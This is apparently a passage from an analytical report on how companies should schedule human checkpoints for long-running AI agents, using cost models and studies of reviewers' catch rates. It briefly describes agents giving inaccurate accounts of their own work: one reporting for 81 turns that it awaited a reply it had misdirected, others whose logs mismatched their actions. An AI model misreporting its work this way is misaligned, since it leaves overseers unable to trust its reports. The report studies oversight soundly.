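If every stretch has even odds, retrying costs an average of $140 from that point, so the reviewer should let the agent try again without correcting it. With the mixture of easy and hard stretches, retrying costs an average of $638, compared with $400 for having the professional do the four hours of work by hand and $178 for correcting the agent. If the reviewer corrects the agent after every first failure, the whole job costs about $636 instead of $1,556.

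So a company needs some idea of why its agent fails, and the best evidence suggests that many failures would recur after a reset. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. For each run they asked where the fatal mistake began, and whether restoring the agent's own state to just before that point would have been enough to correct it. It would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the mistake lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made it again. In the remaining four, the mistake had contaminated information that several agents shared.

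Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which a restart would have achieved little. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for its remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting it from the middle of the run would have returned it to waiting. Even a restart from before the mistake would have left the account with the wrong name.

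The agents' own attempts at recovery had the same defect. In 34 of the 95 runs, the agent responded to the trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the mistake completely, though four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in a slightly different way.

The split between 35 and 56 is tentative. An AI model, Claude, made all the judgments, and no human annotators have repeated them. Nobody reran the systems to see whether a restored agent would have succeeded. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents repaired themselves, which were probably the easier ones. It is still relevant to a human reviewer, who will also mostly see mistakes that the agent could not repair.

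Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that agents recover when they get feedback on what is wrong. In software engineering, the agents' own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message often pointed to the problem. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but they got much less specific feedback and solved only 19% of the tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who only rejects the work leaves the agent much like the computer-use agents, aware of a problem but not of its cause.

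For the billing job, the reviewer can check whether the agent read the documentation that gives the unit. If it skipped that page, a retry may be enough, but if it read the page and misunderstood it, it needs a correction. If the reviewer can't tell which happened, they can have the agent try again. The agent needs help if it repeats the same error, while a different error suggests bad luck.

A correction may also require resetting to an earlier point. In Wang and colleagues' sample of research questions, the fatal mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run but became visible only at the end. If the agent first misread the prices in the plan it wrote in its first hour, the version approved at hour four already contains the mistake. The reviewer then has to correct the plan and have the agent redo everything that followed from it.

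The correction can often be brief, because the agent may already have the information. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the mistake before the run ended. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in front of it but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For failures like these, the reviewer only has to point the agent to the evidence it ignored.

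## Where to place checkpoints in a task

The checkpoints so far have been evenly spaced, which is best when the hazard is constant and every review takes the same time. In practice, some steps are riskier than others, and some reviews take longer. Two recent models account for these differences. One spaces checkpoints almost evenly when all the steps are alike, and the other puts more of them near the start. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how long a late review takes.

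### Working back from the last step

The first model, in *When Should Users Check?*, began with observations of eight people supervising commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same routine. They looked at the final screen to confirm that it was right. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

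The model assigns a time to each part of this routine, and the best schedule of checks is the one with the lowest expected total time. It assumes that a wrong step spoils every later step, and that a person who checks a step can tell whether all the work up to that point is right. After an error, the agent goes back only to the first wrong step, rather than to the last checkpoint as in the earlier formulas, so the company keeps any sound work before the error. The correction doesn't make the agent more reliable, so the redone step has the same chance of success as before.

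Let $V_i$ be the expected time needed to finish the task once a person has verified step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

$$T_{i,j} = c + P_{i,j}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_m\big[(m-i)\,d + f + (j-m+1)\,w + V_{m-1}\big]$$

Here c is the time to confirm, d the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction and w the time to redo one step. $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that every step from i+1 to j is correct, and $F_m$ is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. The person always spends c on the check. If the work is correct, they continue from step j. Otherwise they inspect the steps up to the first mistake, correct it, wait for the agent to redo the rest of the stretch, and continue from the step before the mistake. $V_i$ is the smallest $T_{i,j}$ over all possible positions j. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task,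 which takes the same time under every schedule.

Each $V_i$ depends on the values for later steps, so the calculation works backwards from the end of the task. This method is called dynamic programming. The paper's example has five steps, which the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time, say a minute. The calculation ignores f because every first mistake needs a correction wherever the checks are.

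After step 4 only one step remains, so the only possible check is after step 5. It takes a minute. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case the person spends a minute finding the mistake and another waiting, and is then back where they started. That gives

$$V_4 = 1 + 0.15\,(2 + V_4), \qquad V_4 \approx 1.53 \text{ minutes}$$

After step 3, checking the two remaining steps separately takes 3.06 minutes on average, while checking once at the end takes 2.39. After step 2, a single check at the end is also best and takes 3.22 minutes. From the start, however, it is best to check first after step 2, because the first two steps are the least reliable. The best schedule therefore has checks after steps 2 and 5.

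| Checks after steps | Expected time, excluding the first pass |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 9.0 minutes |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8.0 minutes |
| 2 and 5 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 only | 9.7 minutes |

The paper's own description of the example includes the extra check after step 3, but its formula and stated numbers don't support that check.

When every step is equally reliable and every check takes equally long, the method spaces checks almost evenly. In the paper's simulation of image editing, the agent gets 91% of steps right, a check takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three seconds and redoing one takes ten seconds. With those settings, a check every four steps is best on a long task. When the researchers made four steps in the middle of the task much less reliable than the rest, the method put more checks among them.

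The researchers also compared their calculated schedules with schedules that placed checks at random steps, using 5,000 simulated runs for each setting. The random schedules were slow when they had too few or too many checks. With the right average number, they were only slightly slower than the calculated schedule, so for tasks made of similar steps, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right number of checks.

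### An experiment with 48 people

The researchers then tested the model's schedules with 48 people from a university. Each person supervised a simulated agent on an eight-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step task in the cooking game Overcooked. They supervised each task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The content differed between the two runs, but the error came at the same step. A script fixed the agent's speed and mistakes so that luck would not favour either schedule. To calculate the schedules, the researchers assumed that the agent got 87.5%, 91% and 93% of steps right in the three tasks, respectively. At those rates, it would complete each task without an error about a third of the time.

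Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). The reduction was 17% in shopping, 7% in image editing and 16% in Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most said the extra checks did not disrupt them.

The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The researchers take this as a sign that early checks matter most. However, their comparison was with a single check at the end, which forces the agent to redo almost the whole task after an early error. With evenly spaced checks, an early error wastes no more work than a late one, since the next check is just as close. The result is a good reason to have intermediate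 checks, but provides little evidence on whether to put more of them near the start.

The 13.54% figure may also be too high for ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. In the third of runs that have no error, intermediate checks would only add time. But runs with several errors would raise the average.

Nearly all the time saved by intermediate checks was time spent waiting for the agent. On average, the agent's work took up 78% of each trial, confirming took 13% and diagnosis took 9%. The checks reduced the time spent redoing steps by 22% and diagnosis by 17%, while people spent more time confirming. Diagnosis took only about 22 seconds to begin with, so this saved roughly four seconds. The model treats a second of waiting the same as a second of reviewing, which is reasonable for someone sitting in front of the screen. But if the reviewer can do something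 else while the agent works, a company paying $100 an hour for the reviewer and $5 for the agent would value the two very differently.

The experiment's tasks took about four minutes, too short to test what happens when reviewers do other work between checkpoints. Nobody had to interrupt other work for a checkpoint or remember what an agent had been doing six hours earlier. Each step fitted on a screenshot, and the result was clearly right or wrong. An error in a 16-hour job can waste hours of work, so checkpoints could save much more time, but each review would also take more effort. The model also assumes that people notice every error at a check, although some of the eight people in the preliminary study did not.

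### Why gaps might grow

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) studies a different kind of failure, in which the agent doesn't know exactly what the user wants and its guess becomes less accurate the longer it works without feedback. An agent writing a survey of earlier research, for example, may drift towards papers that its user considers unimportant.

The task has N stages, and the person can afford K reviews. Let ρ(r) be the expected squared error in a stage that comes r stages after the last review. A review improves the stages since the previous one, reducing their error to a fraction κ. Nobody reviews the stages after the final review, so they keep their full error. If the gaps between reviews are $d_0, \dots, d_{K-1}$, the last unreviewed stretch is $d_K$, and a review after stage s costs c(s), the total loss is

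$$J = \kappa\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\sum_{r=1}^{d_j}\rho(r) \;+\; \sum_{r=1}^{d_K}\rho(r) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} c(s_k)$$

Suppose first that reviews take no time or effort. Because the drift grows, the last stage of a long gap has more error than the last stage of a short one. Moving a stage from the long gap to the short one therefore reduces the total error. This remains true until the gaps differ by at most one stage, so near-equal spacing is best.

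Now suppose that a later review takes more effort, because the person has a longer draft to read. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule no gap between reviews is shorter than the one before it. For example, gaps of five stages and then two put the reviews after stages 5 and 7. Reversing the gaps puts them after stages 2 and 7. The total error is the same, since there is still one gap of each length, but the first review now covers a draft of two stages instead of five. The same swap improves any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it. The argument holds even if the drift doesn't grow, so the reviews come earlier because later ones take more effort.

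How far the reviews move depends on how much reading adds to the loss. Luo and Ding give an example with ten stages, three reviews and an error that grows by the same amount with each stage. If a review removes 80% of the error, and reading one more stage of draft adds 0.4 times as much to the loss as one stage's growth in error, the best times to review are after stages 1, 4 and 9. The total loss is 11.0 in their units, compared with 12.0 for reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8. If reading adds enough to the loss, the best plan is to review only the first three stages.

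That last result depends on how the model counts errors. Luo and Ding add up the errors in each stage, so a mistake near the end makes the outcome somewhat worse, whereas in a constant-hazard model one fatal error makes the whole task fail.

For a job with fatal errors, the stretch of work after the last review is crucial. The weaker billing agent has a half-life of four hours, and its 16-hour job can be divided into ten equal stages. If perfect reviews follow stages 1, 2 and 3 and the agent redoes any faulty work, the finished system has only a 14% chance of being right, because the last 11.2 hours go unchecked. The chance is 57% if the last review follows stage 8, and 76% if it follows stage 9. Luo and Ding's theorem doesn't limit the length of the final stretch, but in practice they suggest putting the last review at the very end, which a company with a billing system to deliver should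 certainly do.

### Testing the growing gaps

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two tasks, each with ten stages. In the first, an agent wrote related-work sections for 40 research papers, given only each paper's title and abstract. In the second, it built ten web pages from a short prompt. The reviewer had the paper's real related-work section or a document describing the intended design, which the agent could not see. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge who scored the results from 1 to 10.

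The table gives the scores with their standard errors. In the first study, the amount of reading is the total length of the drafts the reviewer read, in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). In the second study, it is just the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Reading cost | Web pages: score | Reading cost |
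|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

Any review was clearly better than none. In the first study, the timing of reviews made no detectable difference to quality. The five schedules with reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, a range smaller than the uncertainty in the difference between the best and the worst. In the second study, bunching all three reviews at the start or the end scored lower than spreading them out, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, a schedule with growing gaps, scored highest at 7.74, but nearly equal gaps scored 7.56, which is too close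 to tell which is better. The other schedule with growing gaps scored lower than nearly equal gaps.

Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with their rule, since the gaps between reviews never shrink in any schedule with the best trade-off between quality and amount of reading. But four of the five schedules with reviews satisfy the rule, including the one with nearly equal gaps. The only one that breaks it has reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. The experiment can therefore show that it's bad to wait until stage 7 for the first review, but not that growing gaps are better than equal ones. The differences in the amount of reading mostly follow from the set-up, because later drafts are longer.

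The study assumes that late reviews burden people more than early ones, but doesn't measure how much more. Using a language model as the reviewer would also avoid this extra burden, because the model can review the tenth stage of a draft as readily as the first and has no other work to interrupt.

### Equal, growing or shrinking gaps

The two models agree when they make the same assumption about review costs. In one simulation for *When Should Users Check?*, the time needed for a check rose steadily from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 seconds at the last. The best gaps between checks then widened towards the end, as Luo and Ding's rule predicts. Luo and Ding's model gives near-equal gaps when reviews cost nothing.

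Where to place checkpoints depends on whether a reviewer has to reread work that somebody has already approved. In the experiment with 48 people, reviewers didn't, and each check took 38% less time on average than under the end-only schedule. When reviewers read only the new work, the time a check takes depends on the length of the latest stretch, which favours equal gaps. Luo and Ding's reviewer rereads the whole draft every time. The billing job is probably somewhere in between. At hour 12, the reviewer doesn't need to reread every line from the first four hours, but does need to know how the new reports use the tables the agent built in those hours.

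A large rise in the cost of a review lengthens the gaps between reviews only moderately. Suppose a review of the weaker agent costs $20 near the start of the job and $80 near the end. The earlier formula for the best interval then gives gaps of about 3.2 hours near the start and 4.5 hours near the end.

Uncertainty about the agent can also justify checking more often at first. In the earlier example, the company with equal numbers of hard and easy jobs initially estimates the hazard at 18% per hour, then lowers its estimate to 4.4% if the work is still sound at hour eight. With $50 reviews, the same formula gives a gap between reviews of about four hours at the start and about 11 hours after hour eight. The gaps grow only because the company is learning which kind of job it has. One participant in the experiment compared this to supervising a new employee, who can show you just the finished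 work after getting it right several times.

A company that wants to know where its agent goes wrong has a reason to space its checkpoints evenly. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies how hard it is to trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it when inspectors see only the outcome. Evidence about an early step fades with every step that follows, and each checkpoint stops the fading. If the evidence fades at the same rate at every step, even spacing makes the hardest step to judge as easy to judge as it can be. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closest together where the evidence fades fastest.

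The remaining reason to space checkpoints unevenly is a hazard that changes during the task. Engineers face the same problem when they schedule machine inspections. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the best intervals between inspections get shorter over time for a broad class of machine lifetimes with a rising hazard. With a falling hazard, the intervals should get longer.

The size of the adjustment is easy to estimate when reviews are fairly cheap. The best interval is then about $\sqrt{r/(a\lambda)}$, so the number of checks per hour should be proportional to the square root of the hazard at that point. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* uses the same device of a varying density of checks for machines. With a Weibull hazard of shape k, the j-th of n checks should come at about

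$$t_j = T\left(\frac{j}{n}\right)^{2/(k+1)}$$

This assumes that the hazard depends only on how far through the task the agent is, and that the agent loses no useful context when it is reset.

The next table applies the formula to the stronger billing agent, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, on a 16-hour job with four perfect checks. The formula gives the early schedule when k is 0.6 and the late schedule when k is 2. The entries are the expected hours of agent work, including repeated stretches.

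| Hazard shape k | Equal: hours 4, 8, 12, 16 | Early: hours 2.8, 6.7, 11.2, 16 | Late: hours 6.3, 10.1, 13.2, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling) | 19.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| 1 (constant) | 19.0 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| 2 (rising) | 19.1 | 19.6 | 18.8 |

Equally spaced checks are never more than 2% worse than the best schedule in the table. The loss from moving checks in the wrong direction is larger than the gain from moving them in the right one. Hamilton's curves suggest a falling hazard, while Zhao's repeated runs tentatively suggest a constant or rising one, so equal spacing is a sensible default until someone measures the hazard within a job.

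Placement matters more for an agent that often fails between checks. Suppose the weaker agent has a rising hazard with a k of 1.5. With four equally spaced checks, the 16-hour job takes 70.8 hours of work on average. Moving the checks later, as the formula recommends, reduces this to 63.0 hours. Using eight equally spaced checks instead reduces it to 32.9 hours, and the total number of reviews falls slightly because the agent has to repeat fewer stretches. A company in this position would therefore do better to add checkpoints before adjusting their placement.

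Even with a constant hazard, an unreliable agent's first fatal error usually comes early in a failed run, because the agent seldom gets far without making one. If the weaker agent's hazard is constant, half of its failed 16-hour runs will contain a fatal error by hour 3.7, which is 23% of the way through. That is close to the pattern in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, where the typical mistake arose 18% of the way through, so early mistakes alone are not a reason to place checks early.

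Some of these mistakes were present before the work began, which is a better reason for an early check. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault was in how the task was set up, and in most of those a managing agent had given its team a garbled description or the wrong task. The model that Wang and colleagues used to annotate the runs classified 64 of them as cases where a written agreement on the goal, the limits and the standard for success could have exposed the problem. *When Should Users Check?* similarly suggests that agents show people a plan before starting work.

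Checking a plan before the agent starts isn't always worth the time. At $100 an hour, ten minutes with the billing agent's plan costs about $17. If the reviewer skips this check and finds the fault at hour four, a bad plan wastes $20 of agent work and a $50 review. Checking the plan first therefore saves money only if at least about a quarter of plans are faulty, or if the reviewer at hour four is likely to miss the fault.

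## How well people catch an agent's errors

Human reviewers miss some errors, and those errors stay in the approved work. With an imperfect reviewer, the success rate still falls exponentially as jobs get longer, though more slowly than with no review.

### What missed errors do to the model

Suppose that reviewers never reject sound work, and that nobody ever finds an error after one review has missed it. The agent completes a stretch without a fatal error with probability $s = e^{-\lambda\tau}$. If it makes one, the reviewer notices with probability q and the agent tries the stretch again. The attempts end when the reviewer approves the stretch, and the chance that the approved version is sound is

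$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-q)}$$

The whole job succeeds if all T/τ stretches are sound. When the intervals are short, this works out at about

$$P(\text{success}) \approx e^{-(1-q)\lambda T} = 2^{-(1-q)T/H}$$

Review with a catch rate of q removes that fraction of the hazard, so it multiplies the half-life by 1/(1−q). The weaker billing agent has a half-life of four hours. A catch rate of 50% extends that to eight hours, 80% to 20 hours and 95% to 80 hours. Its success rate on the 16-hour job rises from about 6% without review to 25%, 57% and 87%.

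Doubling the length of the job still squares the success rate. With an 80% catch rate, the agent succeeds on 57% of 16-hour jobs but only 33% of 32-hour jobs. To keep the success rate at 90%, reviewers must halve the share of fatal errors they miss each time the job doubles in length, which means catching about 96% of them on the 16-hour job and 98% on the 32-hour one.

The table gives the exact success rates for the 16-hour job.

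| Check every | 50% catch rate | 80% catch rate | 95% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 22% | 53% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 48% | 82% |
| 16 hours (final review only) | 12% | 25% | 57% |

When reviewers are imperfect, checkpoints improve the finished system as well as saving work. If the reviewer looks only at the end, 15 out of 16 attempts are faulty, so the reviewer usually has many chances to approve a faulty system by mistake before seeing a sound one. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would deliver a faulty system 43% of the time.

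A careless reviewer also looks better to a company that tracks only its costs, because the agent redoes fewer stretches of work when errors are missed. With two-hour checks, the job takes an average of 18.7 hours of agent work if the reviewer catches half the errors, compared with 22.6 hours if the reviewer catches them all.

Later reviews may find old errors. Suppose the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing an error at every checkpoint after it arises, not just the first, and can then return the agent to its last error-free state. With two-hour checks, the success rate on the 16-hour job rises from 22% to 68%. On a 32-hour job it is still about 68%, compared with 5% if later reviews never find old errors. The success rate no longer declines exponentially with job length because reviewers have many chances to notice an early error, and only errors from the last few hours are likely to be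 missed.

That result assumes each review has an independent chance of catching an error. A reviewer who doesn't know the database stores prices in cents will miss the pricing error at hour six and again at hour eight. If the reviewer can't see a fifth of the agent's fatal errors for reasons like this, checks every two hours can't raise the success rate above 53%, however often the reviewer rereads the old work. The success rate then declines exponentially with task length again, at a fifth of the original hazard.

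Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they reject a sound stretch with probability φ and the agent then redoes it, the success rate with short intervals becomes

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{1-q}{1-\varphi}\,\lambda T\right)$$

False alarms lower the success rate because each unnecessary repeat gives the agent another chance to make an error that the reviewer misses. With two-hour checks and an 80% catch rate, rejecting 10% of sound work lowers success from 53% to 49% and adds about two hours of agent work. A reviewer who rejects sound and faulty work equally often (φ = q) leaves the success rate at 6%, the same as with no review. If the reviewer investigates a suspicion and then approves the work, the false alarm takes time but doesn't lower the success rate.

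### Measured catch rates

In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?*, people failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. The miss rate was therefore at least one in eight, and higher if some trials contained no error. Two of the misses were in hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, such as when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, all in the cooking game Overcooked, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, so they could have rejected the work but not explained what to correct. They missed the mistake partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

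People do much worse when the errors look plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the tests supplied with the task. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

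The result varied with the defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another. In the easiest task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero. Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people.

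In most of the 43 misses, the participant did review the agent's work. Participants relied on the supplied tests alone in only six. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code. In five they tested for a different problem, and in another five they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't recognise it. In the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants rated their confidence in the faulty solution at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

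Studies of other kinds of work have found similar catch rates. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers. The accuracy figures imply that, when shown the agent's ordinary record of its steps, the employees caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected two of 24 right ones. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are statements in a program that should always be true when it runs. The programmers accurately judged 74% of correct AI-written assertions but 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. They caught 55% of errors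 of four points and 29% of errors of two points.

The last column of the table puts each pair of rates into the formula for the weaker agent, assuming short intervals.

| Study | Work under review | Errors caught | Sound work rejected | Success on the 16-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Kaufman and Murali | AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% | 15% |
| *EduPanel* | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 18% |
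| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed basic tests | 39% | not reported | 19% at most |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found on the web | 54% | 8% | 25% |

Reviewers like these would roughly double, triple or quadruple the agent's success rate, but most of the finished billing systems would still be wrong. The column is only an illustration, because nobody has measured catch rates on a 16-hour job. Participants in the coding and web studies typically spent 4 to 11 minutes on each item, and many were unfamiliar with the work. An employee who knows the billing system might do much better, but someone who has to read two hours' worth of another programmer's work has far more places to miss an error.

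The researchers also chose errors that weren't obvious, which lowers the detection rates. That may be realistic for a capable agent, since it will often have fixed the obvious errors before a reviewer sees the work.

Wide variation in how easy errors are to catch matters as much as a low average detection rate. Suppose half the agent's errors are like the easiest defect in the coding study, with a 75% chance of detection, and half are like the hardest, with an 8% chance. One reviewer catches about 42% of them. A second, independent reviewer raises that to 55%, mainly by catching more of the easy errors. If every error were equally hard to catch, the second reviewer would raise it to 66%.

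### Errors visible before the end

A reviewer at a checkpoint can catch only what is visible then. At hour six, the pricing error is a line of code that treats a column of cents as dollars, and it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the database's documentation. At hour 16, it is an invoice for $4,999 instead of $49.99, which almost anyone would question. The catch rate for the same error can therefore be low at a checkpoint and high at delivery.

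Wang and colleagues' sample of failed runs gives some idea of how often errors are visible early. In 68 of the runs, the record contradicted the agent's mistake, and in 32 of those the contradiction was already there when the agent made the mistake. In the sample's remaining 27 runs, the record contained no such evidence before the end. A reviewer who read only the record would have had no sign of the mistake, although one with outside knowledge might have seen it.

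People may not notice evidence of an error even when it is visible. The AI model that annotated the runs judged that human review could have addressed the fault in 31 of the 95, but never chose it as the most direct remedy. No people took part in these runs, so this is weak evidence about human catch rates, but it suggests that a human reviewer would have caught the fault midway in fewer than 68 runs.

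An agent's account of its work can also mislead reviewers who don't check the work itself. The most common agent error in the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* was a mismatch between the agent's account and what it had done. In one case the activity list recorded a click on July 4th as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed July 9th. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a participant who believed an agent's log of adding three items to a shopping basket, when the basket contained only two of them.

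People seem most useful when they can look at results. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents on three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors, often by seeing in a plot that a result made no scientific sense. The agents found other errors in code and logs. The person might have caught more if the agents hadn't found some errors first, so these percentages aren't catch rates. But they support asking the billing agent for a few sample invoices at hour six, when the reviewer would otherwise see only code and a list of completed steps.

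The same study shows that reviewers also make errors. In one experiment, the reviewer told the team that it had not collected any data, and the lead agent pointed to the data files on disk. A gated agent that accepted every correction would have acted on the mistake.

### Approval habits

Many people review agents by approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

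To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, 13.6% is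 so low that these problems probably don't fully explain it.

People did far better in a browser game by the software developer Alex Wauters, in which they approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that, across more than 40,000 plays, people caught about two-thirds of the threats on average. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

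Players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. Anthropic's study had one threat per session, and testers didn't know what the study was measuring. People may look less carefully for things they rarely find. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Suppose an improved model raises the half-life from the weaker agent's four hours to eight, but reviewers get used to sound work and their catch rate drops from 80% to 50%. The half-life with review then falls from 20 hours to 16, and success on the 16-hour job falls from 57% to 50%.

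Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, and the researchers consider the result only suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

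Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems also erodes the attention and skill that reviewers need. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how fast reviewers of AI agents get worse.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

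That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a caught error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's data also can't show how many errors users let through. Watching works best for errors that are visible while the agent is running, unlike the pricing error.

A reviewer with eight checkpoints in a 16-hour job may be more careful than someone clicking through 50 permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is consistent with people taking substantial decisions more seriously than routine ones, though plans may also be wrong more often.

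Too many checkpoints could still do harm if frequent reviewing lowers the catch rate. In the model, 16 hourly reviews with a 50% catch rate give a success rate of 24%, while eight two-hourly reviews with an 80% catch rate give 53%. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* found it harder to locate errors as the agent's log grew, so the catch rate may also fall when reviews are very far apart. No study has yet measured the catch rate at several review intervals, and a company would need that data to choose an interval.

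### Tools for reviewers

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also varied between displays, so the displays may not explain all of the difference in catch rates. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

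The researchers then built the checklist into a full interface and tested it against the agent's ordinary record. It didn't raise the catch rate, which was again 13 of 24. Participants who found an error did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The interface marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, so a requirement the agent had got wrong could still get a green tick.

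*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people identified errors in an AI system's reasoning more accurately with interactive displays than with plain text, and that an interactive graph worked best. The graph may have helped more than a flowchart of a web search does because readers can check a chain of reasoning from what is on the page, whereas the flowchart doesn't show what the agent failed to look up.

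Automated tests can make an error impossible to overlook, but only if they cover it. When they don't, passing tests can make the reviewer less careful. One participant in the coding study assumed the solution was correct because the supplied tests passed, and the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described using test results as guarantees of correct code. Tests written by the agent are even riskier. An agent that wrongly treats prices as dollars will write tests that do the same. Kaufman and Murali's programmers accepted about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions they saw, and plain-language explanations did not help them overall.

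An AI critic, a second model that reviews the agent's work, could raise the catch rate, but only if it catches errors the human reviewer misses. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%, and the weaker agent's success rate on the 16-hour job rises from 25% to 50%.

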